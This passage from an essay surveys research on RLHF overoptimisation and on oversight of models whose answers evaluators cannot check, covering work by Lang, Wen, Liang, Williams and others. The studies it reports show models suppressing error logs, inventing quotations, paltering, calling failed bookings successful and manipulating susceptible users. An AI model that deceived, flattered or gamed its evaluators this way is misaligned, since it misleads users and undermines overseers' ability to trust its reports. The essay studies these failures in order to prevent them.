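Neither definition refers to intentions. A policy can meet the first one simply because training rewarded whatever looked good.

In their example of deceptive inflation, an agent has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can now try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, but then a failure subtracts 6, because the user dislikes having it hidden. Suppose each attempt succeeds half the time. The average total is then 3.5 points if the agent leaves error messages visible and 3 if it suppresses them.

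When the agent hides a failed attempt, the log doesn't mention CUDA. The evaluator can't tell whether the agent never tried, which totals 1 point, or failed and hid it, which totals −5. If she considers these equally likely, she values the log at −2, while a log that shows the failure is worth −4. Hiding errors therefore appears to be worth 4.5 points on average, and RLHF teaches the agent to do it. To prevent this, she would have to believe that more than five out of six such logs concealed a failure.

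In the overjustification example, the agent can install NumPy, a Python library. Success earns 5 points and failure loses 1. A successful installation leaves no trace in the log unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which then produces a long output. Suppose this output takes away 1 point because the user doesn't want to read it, and attempts again succeed half the time. The quiet installation then averages 2 points and the detailed one 1.5. But if the evaluator thinks that only one silent log in ten means success, the quiet attempt appears to be worth −0.25 points, so RLHF favours the long log that the user doesn't want.

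Trusting the agent more creates the opposite problem. If the evaluator thinks that 90% of silent logs mean success, the agent gets the highest apparent value, 4.5 points, by not installing NumPy at all.

Suppose events fully determine what the evaluator sees, and RLHF settles on a policy that isn't truly best and would not have settled on the best one. Lang and colleagues prove that the chosen policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

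### When the true reward can be recovered

A developer who knew what the evaluator believed could try to correct for what she missed. Whether this works depends on whether different true values would have led her to make different choices. Let $\mathbf{B}$ be the matrix of her beliefs, which turns the true value of each sequence of events into the expected value of each record. Let $\mathbf{\Gamma}$ be the rule that adds up rewards for single moments into the value of a whole sequence. With unlimited comparisons and a correct model of her choices, the developer can recover the true values, up to a constant, exactly when

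$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma} = \{0\}$$

Any change in the rewards that alters the value of some sequence must also alter the evaluator's expectation for at least one record. Otherwise, she would choose the same way with or without the change, and more comparisons couldn't reveal it.

The NumPy example meets the condition but the CUDA example doesn't, because a successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The evaluator's choices therefore reveal only an average value for the two cases. A learning system could assign an extremely high value to suppressing errors when the installation succeeds and still fit the data.

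In four small simulations where ordinary RLHF missed the best policy, training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck, because the data left the values ambiguous. They also show that when the condition holds, small errors in the model of the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered values. The developer still needs to know roughly what the evaluator believes, and beliefs differ from person to person.

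The same reasoning applies to text that an evaluator can read but not understand. If a correct proof and a subtly wrong one look the same to her, her choices can't show that the correct one is worth more.

### Penalties for drifting from the original model

The usual RLHF penalty for straying from the starting model, which some people say already guards against overoptimisation, helps most with extremal Goodhart because it discourages unfamiliar answers. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping the training early, because the gold score depended on how far the model had moved, whatever the penalty. They caution that this could depend on their training settings.

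Limiting optimisation can be worthwhile. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in a simplified model, that optimising a proxy only slightly informative about the true objective can still improve outcomes if the optimiser is weak enough, but leads to catastrophe if the optimiser is sufficiently capable. A developer therefore has to know when to stop, and a test based on votes can only show when votes stop improving, not when quality does.

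A penalty also can't correct a bias in the votes themselves. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how the ideal result of penalised training changes the average of any trait $g$, such as agreement with the user's false beliefs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

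Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The trait becomes more common if it tends to accompany high rewards among the starting model's answers. If the starting model never agrees with false beliefs, optimisation cannot make such agreement more common.

In the best-of-100 example, with the evaluator's score as the reward, the formula gives a change in quality of exactly $(w + \rho)/\beta$. At $w = 0.2$ and $\rho = -0.5$, a penalty strength of 1 lowers quality by 0.3, and a strength of 2 lowers it by 0.15. A stronger penalty reduces the loss but never turns it into a gain.

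Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for agreeing with users by just enough to stop sycophancy from rising. This addresses the bias directly, but it requires someone to identify which of the users' beliefs are false, which is difficult when nobody can check them.

The penalty's success also depends on how often the reward model makes huge errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if extreme errors are very rare, loosening the penalty can bring large real gains. If they are common enough, a model can earn arbitrarily high reward under the penalty while being no more useful than it was at the start. Extreme errors seemed to be very rare in the reward models the paper measured, though it warns that this may not be true of future ones. Even when extreme errors are very rare, quality can fall. This happens in the example with $\rho = -0.5$,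 where everything follows a normal distribution, because the most appealing answers tend to be the worst.

### Averaging several reward models

Another safeguard is an *ensemble*, a group of reward models whose scores the developer combines. An answer that exploits a quirk of one reward model will probably not get an inflated score from the others. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles reduced overoptimisation. They generalised better when their members were pretrained separately than when only the fine-tuning differed. But even the separately pretrained ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all the members made similar errors. Similarly, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a test on school mathematics in which the combined reward from several AI evaluators kept rising while accuracy fell.

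Averaging reward models reduces only the errors they don't share. In the best-of-100 example, suppose each model learns the evaluator's score, $0.2Q + S$, plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Selecting with one model raises quality by 0.35, and selecting with the average of ten raises it by 0.47. No number of models can raise it by more than 0.49, because they have all learned the evaluator's preference for appeal.

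If quality and appeal have a correlation of −0.5, optimising for one reward model lowers quality by 0.55, and optimising for the average of ten lowers it by 0.78. Averaging increases the loss because it predicts the evaluator's preferences more accurately, and she prefers worse outputs.

Disagreement among the reward models doesn't reveal this kind of error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove it with a simple rearrangement. Suppose model $j$ gives an answer the score $q + e_j$, its true quality plus an error. For any feature $h$ of the answer, such as a confident tone,

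$$q + e_j = (q + h) + (e_j - h)$$

The scores are the same whether a confident tone is part of true quality or a mistake that every model shares, so nobody can tell which it is from the scores alone. Afrin and Shihab conclude that a developer needs outside evidence of quality or further assumptions.

### Fresh votes

As the model changes, developers can also collect votes on its latest answers and retrain the reward model with those votes. This is a good remedy for extremal Goodhart, because evaluators see the strange answers that the old reward model scored wrongly, such as 3,000 words of padding, and can vote against those they dislike.

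Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

where $\beta$ is again the fitted constant from their curves. This assumes that the constants stay the same from stage to stage, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of stages. Fresh votes leave the $\alpha$ term unchanged, so they don't remove the shortfall from regressional Goodhart. In simulations with a gold model as the labeller, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but that the improvements began to level off after three rounds and never removed it completely.

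Collecting more votes is also a good way to overcome random mistakes. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed a third of their labels, the gold score still grew with the amount of data in much the same way. But if evaluators share a taste for confident answers, the new votes will reflect it too. In the best-of-100 example, a perfect reward model for an evaluator with a weight of 0.2 raises quality by 0.49, and collecting more of her votes would not change that figure.

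To do better, the company has to raise the evaluator's weight on quality or bring in evidence that doesn't depend on what she finds convincing. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that training signals in general are easier to exploit the less they rest on independent evidence. Afrin and Shihab recommend checking reward models against two outside measures of quality whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact verifier and a separate AI judge. Two similar language models would be less suitable because they might make the same mistakes. But the company has no exact verifier for questions whose answers nobody can check.

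## What happened when models were optimised for approval

The best-of-100 example predicts that when evaluators can barely check answers, optimising for their approval mostly makes the answers look better. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used tasks with known answers, so they could measure approval and accuracy separately, and gave evaluators too little time to check everything.

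### More approval without more accuracy

In the reading task, a model received two possible answers to a question about a passage, and had to pick one and argue for it. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and someone reading at ordinary speed would get through about a fifth of that in three minutes.

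In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could run it on their own test cases. In both tasks, evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried one reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and another trained on Arena votes. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. People in a pilot study typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated this by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. Evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether a model had written them before or after RLHF.

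| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but accuracy barely changed. In the first case, evaluators ended up wrong more often than chance. Condorcet's theorem implies that hiring more evaluators like them would probably have made the majority verdict less accurate.

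Evaluators made more mistakes after RLHF despite taking at least as much care. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the setting, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes after the training.

The evaluators' comments show that before training, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer and then chose the other, which exposed its mistakes. After training it argued consistently, and it supported wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics that evaluators found authoritative. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which the programs passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, against 58.3% for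 the untrained model's, but the evaluator spotted the mistake in the untrained model's program and approved the trained model's.

This result is more worrying than a preference for bold text, because running a program is a form of verification. Passing a couple of simple tests is good evidence that a program works if someone wrote it to solve the problem, but much weaker evidence if it came from a model that was rewarded in training for passing such tests.

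In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct rather than for winning approval. Accuracy rose, and wrong answers gained much less approval. The problem therefore came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning in general.

Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limits or the evaluators' skill, so the study doesn't show how a specialist with several hours would have done. The evaluators also judged one answer at a time. They might have done better if they had seen a right and a wrong answer side by side, each with its own argument.

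### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code. The code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before passing it to the reading model, and it never passed the story to the reward models. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

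The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could not detect whether it did. In the version that used Arena votes, its accuracy fell from about 52% to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two answers. When Chandna and colleagues reran that version, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then gave both the model and the reward model the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The full story therefore explains most of the improvement, but the original decline also depended on the choice of model or prompts.

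This partial replication covers only one of the three settings. No human evaluators took part, so we don't know whether the new model's remaining mistakes were more convincing than before. If they were as convincing as in the original experiment, evaluators would approve 70.2% of the 28% of answers that were wrong, or about 20% of all answers. Before training, they would have approved 46.7% of the 51% that were wrong, or about 24% of all answers. Evaluators would therefore approve slightly fewer wrong answers overall, even though each was harder to spot.

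The programming result is less affected, but the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read.

Wen and colleagues replied that the reward model's limited information was part of the design, because human evaluators can't check everything either. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions this limitation, and they are right that it makes the experiment a poor test of ordinary RLHF. The experiment is a better test of what happens when outputs can no longer be checked. A reward model that has never seen the story is in the same position as an evaluator who can't check a proof, because both can judge only the argument. Training made the arguments more persuasive when nothing in the reward depended on correctness, whereas the same kind of training made the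 answers more accurate when the reward model could see the evidence.

The experiment still leaves out an important case that people worry about, in which a model has relevant facts that its evaluators don't. The reading model usually didn't have the information it needed to answer correctly.

### When the model has the facts

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) created that situation in a simulated shop. An assistant helps a customer choose among three products. It has a table of their features, but the customer can see only the prices. She asks for a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and the researchers vary the information about the cheapest product in the assistant's table. The table below shows how often a small Llama 3 model claimed that this product had the feature, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

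| What the assistant's table said | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In the last row, the assistant had the correct information but still told customers the opposite about two-thirds of the time. Evaluators were more satisfied and now gave over 80% of answers the top rating.

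Liang and colleagues wanted to know whether the model had lost track of the facts or had stopped reporting them. They borrowed the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit, which is speech produced without regard for whether it is true. Their "Bullshit Index" is

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives a statement when a multiple-choice question asks about it, $y$ is 1 if the model tells the customer that the statement is true and 0 if it says that it is false, and $r$ is the correlation between the two. The index is 0 if the model's claims follow its own estimates perfectly. It is also 0 if the model always says the opposite of what it estimates, because a consistent liar has to keep track of the truth. It is 1 if claims and estimates are unrelated. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had not become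 confused about the truth so much as "uncommitted to reporting it".

Of the kinds of misleading language counted, the most damaging was *paltering*, which means using true statements to create a false impression. An adviser palters if she praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its high risk. Paltering became 57.8% more common after RLHF, and the estimated harm it did to a customer's purchase when it occurred nearly doubled. Checking each sentence wouldn't protect the customer, because each one is true.

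These counts are less reliable than the table of claims. An AI judge did the labelling, and when people labelled the same kind of material, they agreed with one another little more than by chance. The AI judge matched their majority verdict 70 to 90% of the time. The increases were also much smaller outside the shop, roughly 4 to 10% on two other sets of questions. The training rewarded only immediate satisfaction, while companies normally combine several reward signals.

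### A few susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined what a model learns when users want to hear different things. They repeatedly trained a small Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models.

In one setting, users talked to the model as if to a therapist, and some gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged them to take drugs or steal. In another, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The model had already gone through safety training, and at first it almost always behaved well in both settings. Within a few rounds of optimisation, it was encouraging drug use and reporting failed bookings as successful. The false booking reports are a case of deceptive inflation, since the user rated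 only what the model told her.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Someone who read 30 random conversations would more likely than not see none with a susceptible user.

Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, improved the model's benchmark scores but barely changed how it treated susceptible users. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model began talking users out of booking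 at all, which is harder to notice and avoids a complaint.

All of this happened in simulations. The researchers wrote the descriptions that made some users susceptible and decided what those users would reward, so the study doesn't measure how many real people behave this way. Paid evaluators are also harder to target, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate it. But Chandna and colleagues, one of whom also worked on this study, accept that training on user feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in real products.

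### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to VentureBeat (2025), users reported that the updated model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

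Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which measures ratings, patterns of use and preferences in side-by-side comparisons. These users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that could have backed up their impression. It chose the users' approval over the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later said "was the wrong call".

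OpenAI published no figures and no experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs-up data, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, which may have contributed to the flattery. We therefore can't be sure how much of it came from the new reward signal. It is clearer that the evidence from users favoured a version the company withdrew within days.

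User feedback also helped OpenAI recognise the problem by Sunday, after the company had monitored early use over the weekend. People who rate one answer may enjoy being told that their idea is brilliant, but they may start to doubt the praise if they hear it about five ideas in a row. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let concerns about behaviour block a release, even when A/B tests look good. The second promise seems more useful, because a measure of long-term satisfaction could also reward flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to return to an adviser who approved of them.

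### Training models to persuade

Companies seldom aim to make their models persuasive, but researchers have done so to study the effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made. Training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both had larger effects than tailoring arguments to the individual. The models persuaded people largely by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) reported that AI was also more persuasive than expert human persuaders.

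Changing someone's political opinion is different from getting her to approve a wrong answer, partly because political opinions depend on values, but persuasion also affects how people evaluate answers. If a model can argue equally well for a right answer and a wrong one, the choice of an evaluator who has only the arguments to go on is not evidence of which is right.

Wen and colleagues found that evaluators could catch the untrained reading model's errors because it contradicted itself, and that training removed those contradictions. If information persuades people, a longer and more detailed answer may reassure an evaluator without being more accurate. She could check the details only if she had enough time, and each additional claim adds to the time she needs.

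### Misleading without intent

Descriptions of these experiments often use words like "lie" and "deceive", which suggest the model meant to mislead someone. The experiments show only that what the model wrote led people to form false beliefs, or would have.

Wen and colleagues call their result "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended" by the developers. Their reading model usually hadn't seen enough of the story to know the answer, so it was guessing rather than concealing what it knew. They also tried a detection method that had been almost perfect at finding flawed code from a model deliberately trained to sabotage its work. On their own RLHF model, the method did little better than chance, possibly because the model had no internal sign that its programs were wrong.

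Liang and colleagues have better evidence, because their assistant's claims differed from its own estimates. They argue that the goals a model pursues in practice can count as its intent. But training made the assistant more likely to claim the feature was present in all three conditions, including the one where the claim was true. A model that had only learned to say yes more often would produce much the same results.

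Williams and colleagues had their model reason in writing before it replied. It nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and it was often willing to manipulate users for their own good. The researchers warn that this written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its reply.

The model's intent makes little difference to the customer who has bought the wrong television, but it matters more for predicting what the model will do elsewhere. A model with a habit of saying yes should make the same mistake everywhere, while one that pursued approval strategically might behave well whenever it predicted that someone would check.

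### Where preference training helped

RLHF has also made models more useful, and sometimes more accurate. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF. People preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI also published results for two kinds of error, one of which increased while the other decreased.

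| Measure | GPT-3 | After training on human-written examples | After RLHF as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA | 22% | 21% | 41% |
| Answers that invented facts missing from a given text | 41% | 8% | 17% |

Preference training nearly doubled the truthful answers on TruthfulQA, which training on human-written examples had not improved. But it also undid part of the progress in reducing invented facts. Evaluators may have recognised popular misconceptions more easily than invented details that didn't appear in a long source text. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed many such errors even with the source in front of them. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the pattern that preference training helps most where evaluators can judge the output.

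In Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment, a reward model based on general human preferences raised accuracy by 23 points, which is further evidence for RLHF.

Developers can also train against sycophancy directly. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the share of sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% for GPT-4o to under 6%, on prompts designed to provoke them. It had scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. This is the company's own measurement, and Williams and colleagues' results show that a good average can hide what happens to a few users. Still, the drop suggests that training on human feedback didn't have to produce the flattery of April 2025.

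Flattery is relatively easy to penalise because a grader can often recognise it without knowing the right answer. If a chatbot responds to a business plan by calling its author a genius, the grader doesn't need to know whether the business will survive. A wrong sign on page 40 of a proof is harder to penalise because somebody has to find it first.

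## Helping evaluators compare what they cannot check

An evaluator who would never find the wrong sign on page 40 might recognise it if somebody pointed to it. Researchers have tried several ways of giving people this kind of help, in a field called *scalable oversight*, which develops methods to help people supervise systems more capable than themselves. These methods are meant to raise $a$, the weight that hidden quality has in an evaluator's choice, whereas style adjustment is meant to remove the effect of surface appeal from votes already cast.

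Better average accuracy doesn't prove that $a$ has risen. Suppose an AI model is right on 75 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and an evaluator who knows nothing about the subject agrees with it half the time. She gets 50 right. If an explanation persuades her to agree 90% of the time, whether or not the model is right, she gets 70 right. She trusts the model more but is no better at telling when it is wrong. A useful test therefore measures evaluators' accuracy separately for the questions the model gets right and those it gets wrong.

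### Questioning the model

The simplest way to help evaluators is to let them talk with the model itself. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that people who could chat with a language model answered hard multiple-choice questions better than either unaided people or the model alone. Participants said they cross-examined the model and asked it for specific information. Ordinary conversation seemed able to help people judge a system that knew more than they did.

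In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) examined the transcripts of 399 conversations about factual exam questions. Participants sent 4.5 messages on average in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. They did best when they sent no messages. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants often answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model told them.

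The message counts are weak evidence on their own, because people probably ask more about questions they find hard. But deference would be enough to produce the gains. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions, and the model is right 70% of the time whether or not she knows the answer. Alone, she guesses on the other 60 and scores 55 on average, while the model scores 70. If she answers the 40 she knows and copies the model on the other 60, she scores 82 and beats both. If all 100 questions are past her verification limit, she copies the model every time and scores 70, the same as the model alone.

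This explanation doesn't account for everything Bowman's team found. Their other task used long stories that participants had no time to read in full, so nobody could have known the answers beforehand. On that task, the number of messages had no clear relationship with accuracy, and some of the gains may have come from real questioning.

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with 106 freelancers in Britain, who each answered 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation from Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, participants stated their confidence in each option, read GPT-4's answer, revised their confidence, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI tools. Half also got a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The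 researchers told all participants that GPT-4 was usually but not always right.

Participants with the lists got 73% of the questions right, and those without got 74%. Always accepting GPT-4's answer would have scored 75%. The lists were not very good. Experts thought only 39% of the questions GPT-4 suggested for its wrong answers would steer a layperson towards the truth.

The research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was still somewhat informative. But many treated finding no contradiction as confirmation. One participant wrote about a wrong answer, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

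Some of this increase in confidence is reasonable. Suppose that 20 minutes of research would turn up a contradiction for 20% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones. Someone who starts 75% confident in an answer and finds nothing should end up 79% confident, even if the answer happens to be wrong. If she finds a contradiction, her confidence should drop to 23%. Her average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall to about 68%. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead, so they gave too much weight to finding nothing.

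Both groups saw GPT-4's answer before they did any research, so we can't tell how they would have done if they had researched first. Recchia and colleagues also caution that they tested simple methods on laypeople, and that their results provide little evidence about stronger methods. Still, anyone who claims that a method helps people oversee a model should show that it beats copying the model's answers.

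### Pointing to the mistake

A model can write the evaluator a *critique*, a list of an answer's faults, so that she doesn't have to search for them herself. If the critique points to a wrong sign on page 40, she may need to read only that page and the one before it to confirm the error.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries. People who read the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that other people had planted to mislead them. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own answers were harder to criticise.

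In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues trained a model called CriticGPT to find mistakes in code. On naturally occurring bugs, evaluators preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. But it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer of these than it did alone, though Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-AI Complementarity* that these teams did no better overall than CriticGPT alone.

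A critic's false objections matter more as real errors become rarer. Suppose 5 of 100 proofs contain an error, and a critic objects to 80% of the flawed proofs and 20% of the sound ones. It raises 4 true objections and 19 false ones. An evaluator who can follow each objection finds 4 of the 5 errors by reading 23 short passages instead of 100 full proofs. An evaluator who can't follow them has to either reject 19 sound proofs along with the 4 flawed ones or ignore the critic.

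### Debate

In a *debate*, two models argue for different answers in front of a judge, who picks a winner. Supporters hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, which would give an honest debater an advantage even when the judge knows less than either model.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test with human judges. The debaters had read a short story that the judges could not see, and argued over the answer to a question about it. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges had some verified evidence.

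That is a large gain, but the judges could have understood the story if they had been allowed to read it. Debate helps less when judges can see the text, which suggests that the debaters were partly just supplying evidence. Lacking access to a text is a different problem from having a whole proof and being unable to follow it.

Simpler debates have helped people less. In a pilot study, Recchia and colleagues let people chat with a model about difficult two-option questions. Participants who also read one argument for each option were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't and 75% for the model alone. Jain and colleagues tried a similar method with people checking facts and found no improvement. They had not trained their model to argue both sides. Participants also got twice as much text as with any other kind of help, so many may have ignored it.

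The newest test, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), used weaker language models instead of humans to judge stronger models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The researchers knew which answers were right. One model proposed an answer and argued for it, then a critic, free to agree or disagree, gave its view. The researchers compared this with a version that had no critic.

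The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and wrong ones. The last column shows how often the judge had worked through the problem for itself when it reached a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score (points) | Judge did its own checking, without → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
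| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said, for instance by running the critic's counterexample through the program. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. The first gain also depended on how the judge's instructions were worded, falling to 7.3 points when they were simpler.

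The debate added almost nothing beyond the critic's opening statement. Judges who read only that statement did as well as those who read the whole exchange, and gave the same verdict 94 to 99% of the time. So debate, at least in this form, helps mainly by giving judges one good critique. Adding a second adviser who wasn't a critic didn't produce the same gain on the programming problems.

Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs of models are too few to establish a rule. They also don't know whether their results carry over to subjects where nobody can run a test. If the results do carry over, people past their verification limit would probably meet the first condition easily, because a strong model would be a better critic than they are. They would have more trouble with the second, because a layperson who reads that a proof fails at step 12 can often do little more than repeat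 the criticism.

### Specialists who rule answers out

Yin and colleagues propose a way to measure an AI model's accuracy with specialists like their cardiologist, who can only rule diseases out.

They start with multiple-choice questions and assign one specialist to each option. For each question, they pick a specialist at random and ask only whether her option is the answer. If she says no, they check whether the AI model avoided the option she ruled out. Let $q$ be the share of ruled-out options that the model avoided, and $K$ the number of options per question. The model's accuracy is then approximately

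$$\hat{A} = (K-1)\,q - (K-2)$$

Suppose there are four options and the model avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time. Its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. A model that is right 70% of the time is wrong 30% of the time, and in a third of those mistakes it picks the option the specialist ruled out, which is 10% of the time overall.

Ruling out one option gives less information than naming the right one, so this takes more judgments. To match the precision of $n$ full answers, a company needs

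$$n\left(1 + \frac{K-2}{A}\right)$$

rejections, where $A$ is the model's true accuracy. That is about four rejections per full answer in the example above. With 16 options and a model that is right only 20% of the time, it is 71.

On a set of medical abstracts, rejections alone gave an accuracy of 68.8%, compared with 70.4% from full answers. On a small set of Japanese financial reports with 16 industries to choose from, they gave 10.8%, compared with 19.4%, with a very large margin of error. Yin and colleagues also used such scores to guide the automatic design of AI systems, which outperformed systems that people had designed.

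The researchers generated the rejections from answer keys without involving any specialists, so every rejection was correct. Real specialists make mistakes, and the formula magnifies them. If a specialist wrongly rejects the right answer 5% of the time when asked about it, the estimate in the four-option example drops from 70% to about 67%.

The method makes human judgments depend on hidden quality again, because the cardiologist judges the patient's heart from her own knowledge and doesn't need to see the AI's polished explanation. But it only works if the problem comes with a list of options that includes the right one, and if each option has someone qualified to reject it. Without such a list, the cardiologist can rule out heart disease, but every other disease remains possible, including any that nobody has thought of.

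### Solutions that people can follow

Another approach is to change the answer instead of helping the evaluator. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They found that training a strong model only to get the right answer can make its solutions harder to follow. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging these solutions.

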